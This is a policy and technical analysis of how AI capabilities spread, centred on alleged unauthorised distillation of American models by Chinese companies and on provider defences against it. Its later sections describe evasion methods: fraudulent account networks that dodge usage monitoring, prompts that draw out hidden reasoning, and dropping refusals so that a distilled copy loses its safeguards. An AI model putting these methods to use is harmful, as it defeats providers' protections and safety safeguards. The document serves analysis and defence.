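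Capabilities can therefore spread widely while the leader stays ahead. The lead may even grow, because the largest developers have increased their spending faster than others. The lead shrinks where extra performance stops being useful. Classifiers had passed 99 percent accuracy on handwritten digits by the early 2000s, so further progress gave the leaders almost no advantage while everyone else caught up. Dangerous capabilities may have similar ceilings. If a model can already find every flaw in a program, a better model is no more useful for attacking it.

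### How fast training compute falls

Researchers disagree widely about how quickly better methods reduce the compute a capability needs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction per year, usually rounded to threefold. The estimate covers only pretraining and uses models from 2012 to 2023.

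Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then separated the effect of compute from the effect of better methods:

C = k log F + b

*C* is the model's capability, *F* is its training compute, *k* is the benefit of extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the data and methods. The estimate of *k*, an average of 0.168, comes from comparing models that Meta had trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To match a year's rise with compute alone, a developer would have needed about six times as much compute (exp(0.297/0.168)).

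The estimate of *k* is based on only twelve models from three generations of Llama. The first two generations give yearly rates of five and four, but Llama 3.1 gives twenty. The full range is from one (no improvement) to fifty.

The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on AI risk. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures catch-up, meaning how much less compute later models need to match an earlier one. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, the analyst fits a line through the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach it. The median reduction is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. The analyst settles on 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

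Shah, one of Ho's co-authors, objected that the method was unreliable because its results ranged from a rate of about 2 at one score level to about 30,000 at another. He also thought that developers of recent models had tuned them more for the tests. And reasoning models can need less training compute because they use more to answer each question, which the analysis doesn't count. Shah also objected that two inefficient models from Meta and xAI had produced the result, but this objection failed when MIRI's analyst left them out and got 16 and 44. Shah agreed that three was too low for catch-up. The two then made similar forecasts for the following year. Shah expected a fall of about 13 times, and the analyst expected 20.

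Much of the remaining gap comes from which models each estimate includes. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled, while MIRI's analyst included them because followers do learn from existing models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two Qwen models as a check. The newer one came out seven and a half months later and beat the older one with about a tenth of the training compute. But Alibaba had distilled the newer model from larger ones, and that figure excludes the compute used to train them. The lower estimates are the better guide for a developer that rebuilds a capability without copying anyone.

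*The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's 2026 review of these and other estimates, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

These differences become very large over several years. The table starts with a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train (about thirty times the compute for DeepSeek's base model) and shows what it would take three years later. The last two columns assume, as before, that a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour.

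| Yearly fall | Source | FLOP after three years | Cost of final run | Chips for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10²⁶ | $139 million | 32,000 |
| 3 times | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $5.1 million | 1,200 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 4.6 × 10²³ | $640,000 | 150 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 10²³ | $139,000 | 32 |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 2.4 × 10²² | $34,000 | 8 |
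| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | $640 | 1 |

If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, only well-funded companies can afford to rebuild the capability, while at a factor of six a university department could too. The last row is hard to believe as a forecast, because it would mean training the whole model with less compute than the earlier distillation example needed for one pass of fine-tuning. A rate that high probably can't last three years, at least for a developer that starts from scratch.

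Chips also get cheaper. If operations per dollar double every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report for AI chips, the costs after three years fall by a further factor of 2.8. But the table leaves out salaries, experiments and failed runs. Chip time for the whole GPT-3 project cost about four times as much as the final run.

The rate may also depend on the size of the model. Epoch AI discusses an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than its predecessor at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the gains from other improvements also grow with scale, measurements on small models are a poor guide to their effect at 10²⁶ FLOP.

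### Know-how that papers leave out

All these estimates assume that somebody still knows how to train large models. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) question a similar assumption, that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented. They argue that bomb designers rely heavily on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, much of this knowledge would disappear with them, and a later programme would have to reinvent parts of the weapon rather than simply copy it. In this limited sense, they say, the world would have uninvented nuclear weapons.

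MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on the history of weapons programmes and on designers' recollections. In an article for The Independent, they recount that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, because the work would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

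Training a large model also takes tacit knowledge. Expertise was the second-largest obstacle to copying GPT-3, and the DAPO researchers got a poor result when they first tried DeepSeek's published method. If every developer stopped training large models for twenty years, a new team would probably repeat many of their predecessors' mistakes.

The argument is much weaker once a trained model exists. According to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, MacKenzie and Spinardi define explicit knowledge as information that can be put into words or symbols, and so stored and copied in documents or computer files. A weights file fits that definition in one important respect. Nobody can read the model's skills out of the numbers, but people can use those skills by running the file, even if everyone who trained the model has retired. A stored bomb also works without its designers for a time,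 but its parts age, and building another takes fissile material and a factory, whereas a weights file can be copied exactly.

Running an open model still takes some skill, though much less than training one. In 2022, Rethink Priorities estimated that a very good computer science graduate who had taken a course in language processing would need three months to get BLOOM, an open model the size of GPT-3, running independently. One day's use would then cost $240. Models can also fill some gaps in a team's knowledge, as Inkling did when it fine-tuned itself.

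A long halt in AI development could therefore erode people's ability to build better models, but existing capabilities would last as long as somebody kept the weights. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, says the loss of tacit knowledge helps make disarmament hard to reverse. For AI, losing tacit knowledge would achieve little unless people also deleted every copy of the weights.

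### Secrecy and the shortage of chips

Frontier developers now publish much less about their methods than they used to. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. In 2025, MIRI's analyst had to leave out leading closed models, including o1, because nobody outside the companies had good estimates of their training compute. Epoch AI found in 2026 that developers had released too little information about the compute they use after pretraining for anyone to measure a trend.

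Secret data may hold replicators back more than secret algorithms do. Epoch AI suspects that most of the measured efficiency gains come from better training data, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, including on practice tasks for RL. A paper about a model's design doesn't include this data. If Epoch AI is right, the compute needed by a replicator working only from papers will fall more slowly than the industry averages suggest.

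Secrecy did not stop DeepSeek from matching o1 within four months, though. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Thinking Machines Lab have all published detailed accounts of their own models, so a follower doesn't need the leader's paper if a close competitor has written one. Delaying publication can still slow the spread of a capability. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, and thinks both delays slowed the spread of such models.

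A shortage of chips is harder to get around. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes University of Chicago research that found the most important algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and test, because small experiments didn't show their full benefit. Someone replicating such an advance can skip most of the search for it but still has to get the method working on a large model.

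Long tasks make the shortage worse, because a model has to attempt them many times during RL. DeepSeek wrote in 2025 that testing software engineering work took so long that it had done little large-scale RL on such tasks. As a result, R1 was not much better at them than DeepSeek's previous model. A developer with few chips can't run as many of those tests at once as one with plenty, so it has to choose which skills to rebuild first.

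## The disputes over unauthorised distillation

Since January 2025, American AI developers and the US government have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. Both sides accept that distillation is an ordinary way to train models. They disagree about whether the Chinese companies did anything wrong, and people who know the industry disagree about how much the distillation helped those companies.

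### From OpenAI's suspicion to a government advisory

DeepSeek's app became the top free iPhone app in January 2025, days after the company released R1. OpenAI then said it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling OpenAI's models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. DeepSeek was one of the companies OpenAI investigated, but OpenAI did not publish its evidence.

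OpenAI gave more detail in a February 2026 memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on competition with China. In a passage quoted by Just Security, a journal of law and national security, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect American models' outputs automatically and went through third parties to get around its restrictions. Google also published a report on distillation of its models in early 2026. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who heads a research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all detected Chinese firms distilling their models and considered it a breach of their terms of service.

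Anthropic published the first detailed figures on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies allegedly went through resellers.

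In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that President Trump was preparing to visit Beijing the following month.

In June, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 study by the American think tank SCSP, reports that the exchanges took place between 22 April and 5 June and involved almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

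By July, US Commerce Department officials had met Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned them that some collection of American models' outputs could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft, but made no concrete commitment, according to a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Also in July, Moonshot denied an accusation that it had distilled an American model to train its newest one, Kimi K3.

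On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge about Kimi K3 and added many others in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

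Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The counts in the table come from this report and Anthropic's February report, and all are minimums.

| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
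| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

The seventh company is SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. Alibaba's figure of 151 million covers some of the same period as the 28.8 million from June, so the two can't be added.

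### How strong the evidence is

SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's February and June counts, and the same seems to be true of the September ones. Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, account details and the timing of requests, and in some cases other firms had seen the same customers on their own services. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. But Anthropic has not released its records of who sent what, so outsiders can't tell how it treated doubtful cases.

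Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and supports US export controls on advanced chips, which it says the distillation campaigns make more necessary. These interests are a good reason for someone else to check its counts, though they don't make the counts wrong.

The counts could be wrong in two ways. A provider may mistake an ordinary customer for a distiller. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading American developers set up, acknowledges that detection is difficult because each of the common distillation methods also has harmless uses. A provider may also attribute requests to the wrong company. Anthropic found that some accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies buy from the same resellers.

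Even if the counts of exchanges are correct, some exchanges may not have produced training examples. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If it had kept up that rate from May to July, these requests would make up about 12 percent of its 23 million exchanges. Moonshot saved at least some of the answers for training, but the requests also served its customers. Zhipu used most of its 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to clean up text it had already collected.

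Some of the best evidence that Chinese developers distil American models comes from the developers themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for its November report. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and using the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described a more systematic procedure using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patent applications found military-linked institutions doing similar work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026).

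These documents are strong evidence that the practice is common in China, but much weaker evidence about the campaigns that Anthropic describes. The research projects were small, and the researchers published what they had done, which people don't usually do with something they think they must hide.

Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but do not instruct companies to distil American models. Chinese developers recently asked the industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection, according to one person familiar with the discussions. This suggests the government had not given them clear rules, though it could still have known, as the agencies say it probably did.

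### Problems with the advisory's dates

The agencies' advisory is weakest on DeepSeek. The agencies allege that the company distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Two of the listed models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out on 7 August and 29 September 2025, after the alleged period and too late to have contributed to the original R1 or V3. Of the twelve, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini", if that means GPT-4o mini, were available when R1 came out.

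The charge could still be true of later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released new versions of V3 until that December. But R1's original release was the one that convinced many people that China was catching up, and most of the list cannot have anything to do with it. The agencies do not seem to have corrected the dates, and China's commerce ministry did not mention the dates in its reply.

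The agencies also allege that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic, which should have the records, says the campaigns it detected were aimed at its Opus models. It says one distillation case involved Fable, but the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. The two accounts don't match well, though the agencies may have other sources or Anthropic may have left something out. The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, but OpenAI published that model's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, so Moonshot would not have needed to bypass any restriction to learn from it.

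Their objection to DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million is only partly convincing. They call the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek itself said that the figure covered only V3's final training and excluded earlier research and experiments. But purchased answers would probably not add much. At the earlier example's price of $20 per million output tokens, 10 billion tokens cost $200,000. DeepSeek would have had to buy 280 billion tokens to double the $5.6 million.

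These problems suggest that the agencies compiled the list carelessly. They don't refute the general charge, which Anthropic's reports and Chinese publications support. But the agencies did not publish their evidence, so the list adds less to the case than its length suggests.

### The replies from China

Most of the accused companies have said little in public. Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its report in Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

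DeepSeek had given its fullest answer a year earlier, when Nature published its R1 paper in September 2025. It told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It also maintained that it had not deliberately put OpenAI's answers into its pretraining data. Both statements are about the original R1 and its base model, so they don't address the later charges about Claude.

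China's government replied to the advisory the next day. The commerce ministry said the accusation had no factual or legal basis, and warned of countermeasures if the United States used it to suppress Chinese companies. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) has a full translation. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to self-reliance and international cooperation, though she said she had not read the specific reports. A policy centre at Fudan University had already described the American campaign as a new round of technology controls that reflects unease about China's open models.

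The commerce ministry mainly argues that the United States applies a double standard, because American companies distil Chinese models too. It is right that American companies do this. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models, and Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling partly on data from Kimi K2.5. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the American research institute Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese ones. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Qwen's share of new models derived from open ones rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026.

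In these cases, though, the Chinese developers had published their weights for others to use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. The treatment of xAI, an American company, is a better example of a double standard. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered, "Partly." Yet the agencies' advisory names xAI's Grok only as a target of distillation.

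The commerce ministry also calls the geographical restrictions in some American companies' user agreements unfair. Anthropic won't sell Claude to Chinese companies, citing national security, and argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The experiments by Gudibande and colleagues suggest that whether safeguards survive depends on the distiller, since their copies of ChatGPT easily learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT did. A distiller who wants a model without safeguards can leave the refusals out of the training data.

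Many critics also point out that American developers trained their own models on other people's work without asking. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The judge had ruled in June that training a model on books could be fair use, which in American law allows some copying without permission. A company that relies on this ruling can't easily claim that learning from somebody else's text is theft in itself. It can still object to false identities and broken agreements, just as the authors could still object to pirated copies.

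### What the law covers

LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, quotes Kratsios as calling legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. No general law forbids distillation, so a developer who wants to sue has to show that the distiller broke an agreement, took something the law protects or entered a computer system illegally. Courts have decided related cases, but none seems to have ruled on distilling a language model.

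Breach of contract is the most obvious claim. OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids training competing systems without permission. Lambert calls this a legal grey area because developers have largely not enforced such terms. The terms would also be hard to enforce against a company in China. If the company bought access through a reseller, the reseller may be the only party that accepted them, and an American court's judgment is difficult to collect there.

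American courts also disagree about whether a contract can forbid copying material that copyright does not protect, a question that distilled text raises. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence against a man who had resold telephone listings from a CD. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a judge in California dismissed X's claims against a company that collected its users' posts. He found that X was using its terms to control copying that federal copyright law leaves others to control.

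Copyright is probably of little help to the developer. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work must have a human author to get copyright in the United States, so a model's answer to a short prompt probably has none. OpenAI's terms also transfer any rights it has in an output to the customer. Courts in other countries may recognise copyright in a model's outputs, but won't necessarily give it to the developer. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture and gave it to the man who had written the prompts, a role the distiller would have in a distillation case.

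Trade secret law is more promising. US law protects valuable information from being acquired by improper means if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Misrepresentation counts as improper, but reverse engineering does not. A model's ordinary answers are hard to call secret when the developer sells them to millions of people, but its hidden reasoning traces are a better candidate. Toner says distillation could count as taking trade secrets by improper means if it lets a company recreate a competitor's training data.

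In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a company had used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. A federal appeals court held that, although anyone could look up a single quote, taking so many could still be misappropriation of the secret database behind them. A developer could argue that millions of answers similarly reveal something secret about its model. The comparison is imperfect because the quotes came straight from the database, while a distilled student only approximates its teacher. Toner's example of a successful prosecution is the much simpler case of Linwei Ding, whom a court found guilty in January 2026 of taking confidential files from Google while he worked there. It was the first conviction in an AI case under the Economic Espionage Act.

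The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is entitled to use a database does not break this law by using it for a forbidden purpose. A customer with a genuine account who trains a competing model on the original model's answers is in a similar position. But in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found Power Ventures liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. A distiller who keeps opening accounts after a ban looks more like Power Ventures.

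Anthropic also alleges the use of stolen credit cards and stolen access credentials, which would be illegal whatever the purpose. The difficulty here is showing who did it. If a reseller stole the credentials, a prosecutor would have to prove that the AI company knew.

The legal risk of distillation therefore depends heavily on how the distiller got access. A company that buys answers openly risks little more than a contract claim, while one that uses stolen credentials could face criminal charges for collecting the same text. Lambert would call the second kind of conduct abuse or jailbreaking rather than distillation.

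### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner similarly thinks distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the only factor or even the primary one.

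The reported quantities are large enough to matter, since DeepSeek's student models learned a great deal from about 800,000 examples. Anthropic's latest counts are about 189 times that number for Alibaba, 29 times for Moonshot, 15 times for DeepSeek, 4 times for Zhipu and about half that number for Xiaomi.

This comparison exaggerates the amount of training data, especially for agents. Each of DeepSeek's examples was a complete answer, while an agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish one task. At 80 exchanges per task, the length of the longest tasks in Lauffer and colleagues' experiments, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to about 1.9 million tasks and DeepSeek's 12.1 million to about 150,000. A distiller would discard some of these tasks, and the counts include exchanges used for grading and cleaning. But Muennighoff and colleagues got a large improvement from 1,000 well-chosen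 examples, so even a small fraction of these exchanges could be valuable.

In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, Lambert made a similar estimate for Anthropic's February figures. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion. His own team used 20 billion tokens in the main fine-tuning stage of its Olmo 3 model. He thinks the extra data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but doesn't consider it a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' abilities, partly because the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning. In that stage the student has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computing power.

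He judged the effect on DeepSeek negligible because 150,000 exchanges are hardly enough for a serious experiment. Anthropic later counted about 80 times as many exchanges over a two-week period, so his judgement no longer holds for DeepSeek's more recent models.

Jacob Klein, who works on threat investigations at Anthropic, told Fox News that the company could not precisely quantify the Chinese models' improvement either, though he called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial". Anthropic's September report says that in the company's own experiments, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. The report gives no scores or details that would let others check this.

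The White House has made a more modest claim about the results. Kratsios wrote in April that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that he warned the copies may appear comparable "on select benchmarks". If so, distillation explains part of the apparent catch-up by making the copies look closer to the originals than they are. This fits Epoch AI's finding that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones.

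Benchmark scores can't settle the argument. SCSP compares the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, reading approximate values off a chart. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, and then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

A change in the gap has at least three parts:

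change in gap = leader's gain − follower's own gain − follower's gain from distillation

The scores show how much the leader and the follower each gained, but not how much of the follower's gain came from its own work and how much from distillation. Suppose the leader gains 10 points and the follower 20. The gap shrinks by 10 points whether the follower gained 18 from its own work and 2 from distillation, or 8 from its own work and 12 from distillation. This is why SCSP writes that "convergence does not establish causation".

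The timing is also weak evidence of how much distillation narrowed the gap between American and Chinese models. Most of the narrowing came before the campaigns Anthropic reported, and the gap grew during 2025, when the agencies say distillation was already under way. This seems to count against a large effect, but Chinese developers may have distilled models earlier without anyone noticing. The gap may also have grown in 2025 because American developers sped up, and it might have grown more without distillation.

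Assigning distillation a percentage of the credit for a model's capabilities may not make sense. A student with a poor base model learns little from a good teacher, and a good base model may improve much more with a teacher than without one. If removing either the teacher or the good base model would delay a developer by six months, each is responsible for the same six months, and their shares add up to more than 100%. An American official can therefore call distillation the main reason for a model's capabilities while a Chinese engineer calls it one of several, without either being wrong about the facts.

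A developer could answer a narrower question by training the same model twice, once with a competitor's outputs and once without, and comparing the results. The earlier comparisons of distillation with reinforcement learning come close to this experiment. Distillation did better when R1 was the teacher, but usually did worse with the much smaller teachers that Javaheri and colleagues used. The benefit therefore seems to depend on how far ahead the teacher is in the skill being copied.

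If that also holds at the frontier, distillation should help most where American models still have a clear lead. In February 2026, Lambert thought no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent, and Anthropic's reports show Chinese companies asking mostly for agent work, coding and reasoning. Distillation could plausibly account for a large share of the catch-up in those skills. It probably accounts for much less of the catch-up in older skills, such as school mathematics, now that Chinese developers have strong models of their own to learn from.

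Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that because Chinese companies distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". But they could get ahead if they also improve the distilled model with reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes much of this to Anthropic's own distillation of Opus. He still thinks a Chinese company is unlikely to overtake the leaders this way.

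Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, expects that ending distillation would temporarily set back some Chinese labs. He thinks independent labs would suffer most, while large technology companies could draw on their own data, such as ByteDance's videos or Xiaomi's records of how people use its devices.

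## What slows the spread

American developers have made distillation harder, though nobody has stopped it, and the US government has restricted Chinese companies' access to chips. The developers' defences protect only closed models.

### Identity checks and usage monitoring

A provider can ask customers to prove who they are and can watch for suspicious use, but a single request rarely identifies a distiller. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any customer might send that once. Distillers sent variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, so a monitor has to compare accounts.

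Distillers make detection difficult by spreading their requests across many accounts. The 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba-affiliated operators came from almost 25,000 accounts over about 45 days, or roughly 26 exchanges per account per day. A programmer working with an AI agent can easily exceed that. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, and one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing distillation requests with unrelated ones.

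Checks and bans still raise the price of distillation. If an answer costs *p*, a new account costs *a*, and the provider bans each account after *n* answers, the distiller pays

cost per answer = p + a/n

In the earlier example, an answer cost ten cents. If an account costs $20 to set up and lasts for 1,150 answers, it adds less than two cents to each one. To double the price of an answer, the provider would have to raise the cost of an account to $115 through stricter identity checks, or ban accounts after 200 answers through better monitoring, and a well-funded company could still afford the doubled price.

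Mistakes in detecting distillers harm ordinary customers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them run by distillers, and its monitor catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It will flag 22,500 distillers and almost 100,000 innocent customers. The provider can ask flagged customers for documents instead of banning them, but this delays legitimate work and shuts out people who can't or won't identify themselves. Just Security reports that Anthropic has tightened its checks on the kinds of access that fraudulent accounts exploit most, which at least spares customers who use other kinds.

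### Hidden reasoning traces

The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies selling reasoning models usually hide the full reasoning trace. They may show a summary instead. Distillers therefore don't get the part of the output that helped student models most in the 2025 experiments, but they still get the final answers. When the model works as an agent on the distiller's own computer, the distiller also gets the commands it runs there.

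The Forum describes several ways to get reasoning from a model whose original trace is hidden. A distiller can ask the model to explain its reasoning in the answer, to criticise and improve the steps of a draft solution, or to grade an answer and explain the grade in detail. Each request makes the model write new reasoning that the customer can see. Teachers and researchers make the same requests for harmless reasons, so a provider can't simply block them.

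The evidence on how well hiding reasoning traces works is mixed. OpenAI hid o1's traces, but DeepSeek matched o1 within four months. More recently, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, cites a report by The Information that hidden reasoning has become a problem for DeepSeek. Hiding traces probably hinders a developer that wants to copy the newest skills more than one that can produce good traces with its own models.

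Showing only a summary of the model's reasoning also makes its work harder for every user to check. Someone who can't judge a medical or legal answer directly might still notice a bad assumption in the full reasoning, but a summary may leave that assumption out.

### Outputs altered to be poor training data

A provider can also let customers see the reasoning but change it so that a student model learns less from it. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, makes this change as the model writes. A language model usually has several plausible next tokens, and the method shifts the choice towards those that would increase a student's errors after training. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method's main weakness is its effect on customers, because the text is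 often unnatural or incoherent at settings strong enough to hinder a student.

Ma and colleagues let the teacher finish and then have a second model rewrite the trace, keeping the final answer correct. The simplest version just tells the second model to make the trace less useful for training. In a stronger version, another model proposes new instructions and the researchers score each one by

f = Σ (accuracy after training on original traces − accuracy after training on rewritten traces)

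where the sum runs over a set of test students. The proposing model sees the earlier scores and tries to beat them.

The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and the students had between 1 and 3 billion parameters. With the best instructions, the students scored below 20 percent on two sets of mathematics problems. Training on the rewritten traces reduced accuracy by up to 61.3 percent compared with training on the originals. Paraphrasing the rewritten traces before training made the students worse still. Stronger students lost more accuracy than weaker ones, apparently because they learned the bad reasoning better.

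The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3 percent on one set and 22 percent on the other, but only because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. The rewriter, gpt-oss-120b, was much larger than the teacher. A frontier developer has no stronger model to rewrite its best model's traces, so it shouldn't expect this gain, and it would have to pay to run a second model on every answer. Distillers also test their students, and if a student suddenly got worse, they could drop the traces and use only the final answers, or switch to another teacher.

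Ma and colleagues also used rewriting to plant a watermark, a secret association between a trigger and a response, in a tenth of the traces. A student trained on these traces tends to give the response when given the trigger. With 20 test questions, the researchers identified at least 99 percent of the students trained on marked traces and wrongly accused at most 2 percent of the others. A watermark doesn't prevent copying, but it could let an outsider check an accusation without seeing the provider's customer records. The public evidence against the Chinese companies doesn't allow such a check. The researchers assumed that a distiller used only one teacher.

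*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (LADS), from May 2026, leaves each answer's quality alone. A model's answer depends on the prompt and on random numbers, which decide among the likely tokens. A computer generates those numbers from a starting value, the seed. Diao and colleagues sort prompts into buckets by meaning and choose the seed with a secret function:

seed = S(i, a)

Here *i* is the bucket and *a* is how many prompts the account has sent in that bucket. If fifty accounts each ask the same question for the first time, they all get the same seed and therefore the same answer, where a distiller would normally get fifty different ones. An account that asks again gets a new seed, so a customer with one account can't tell that the defence exists.

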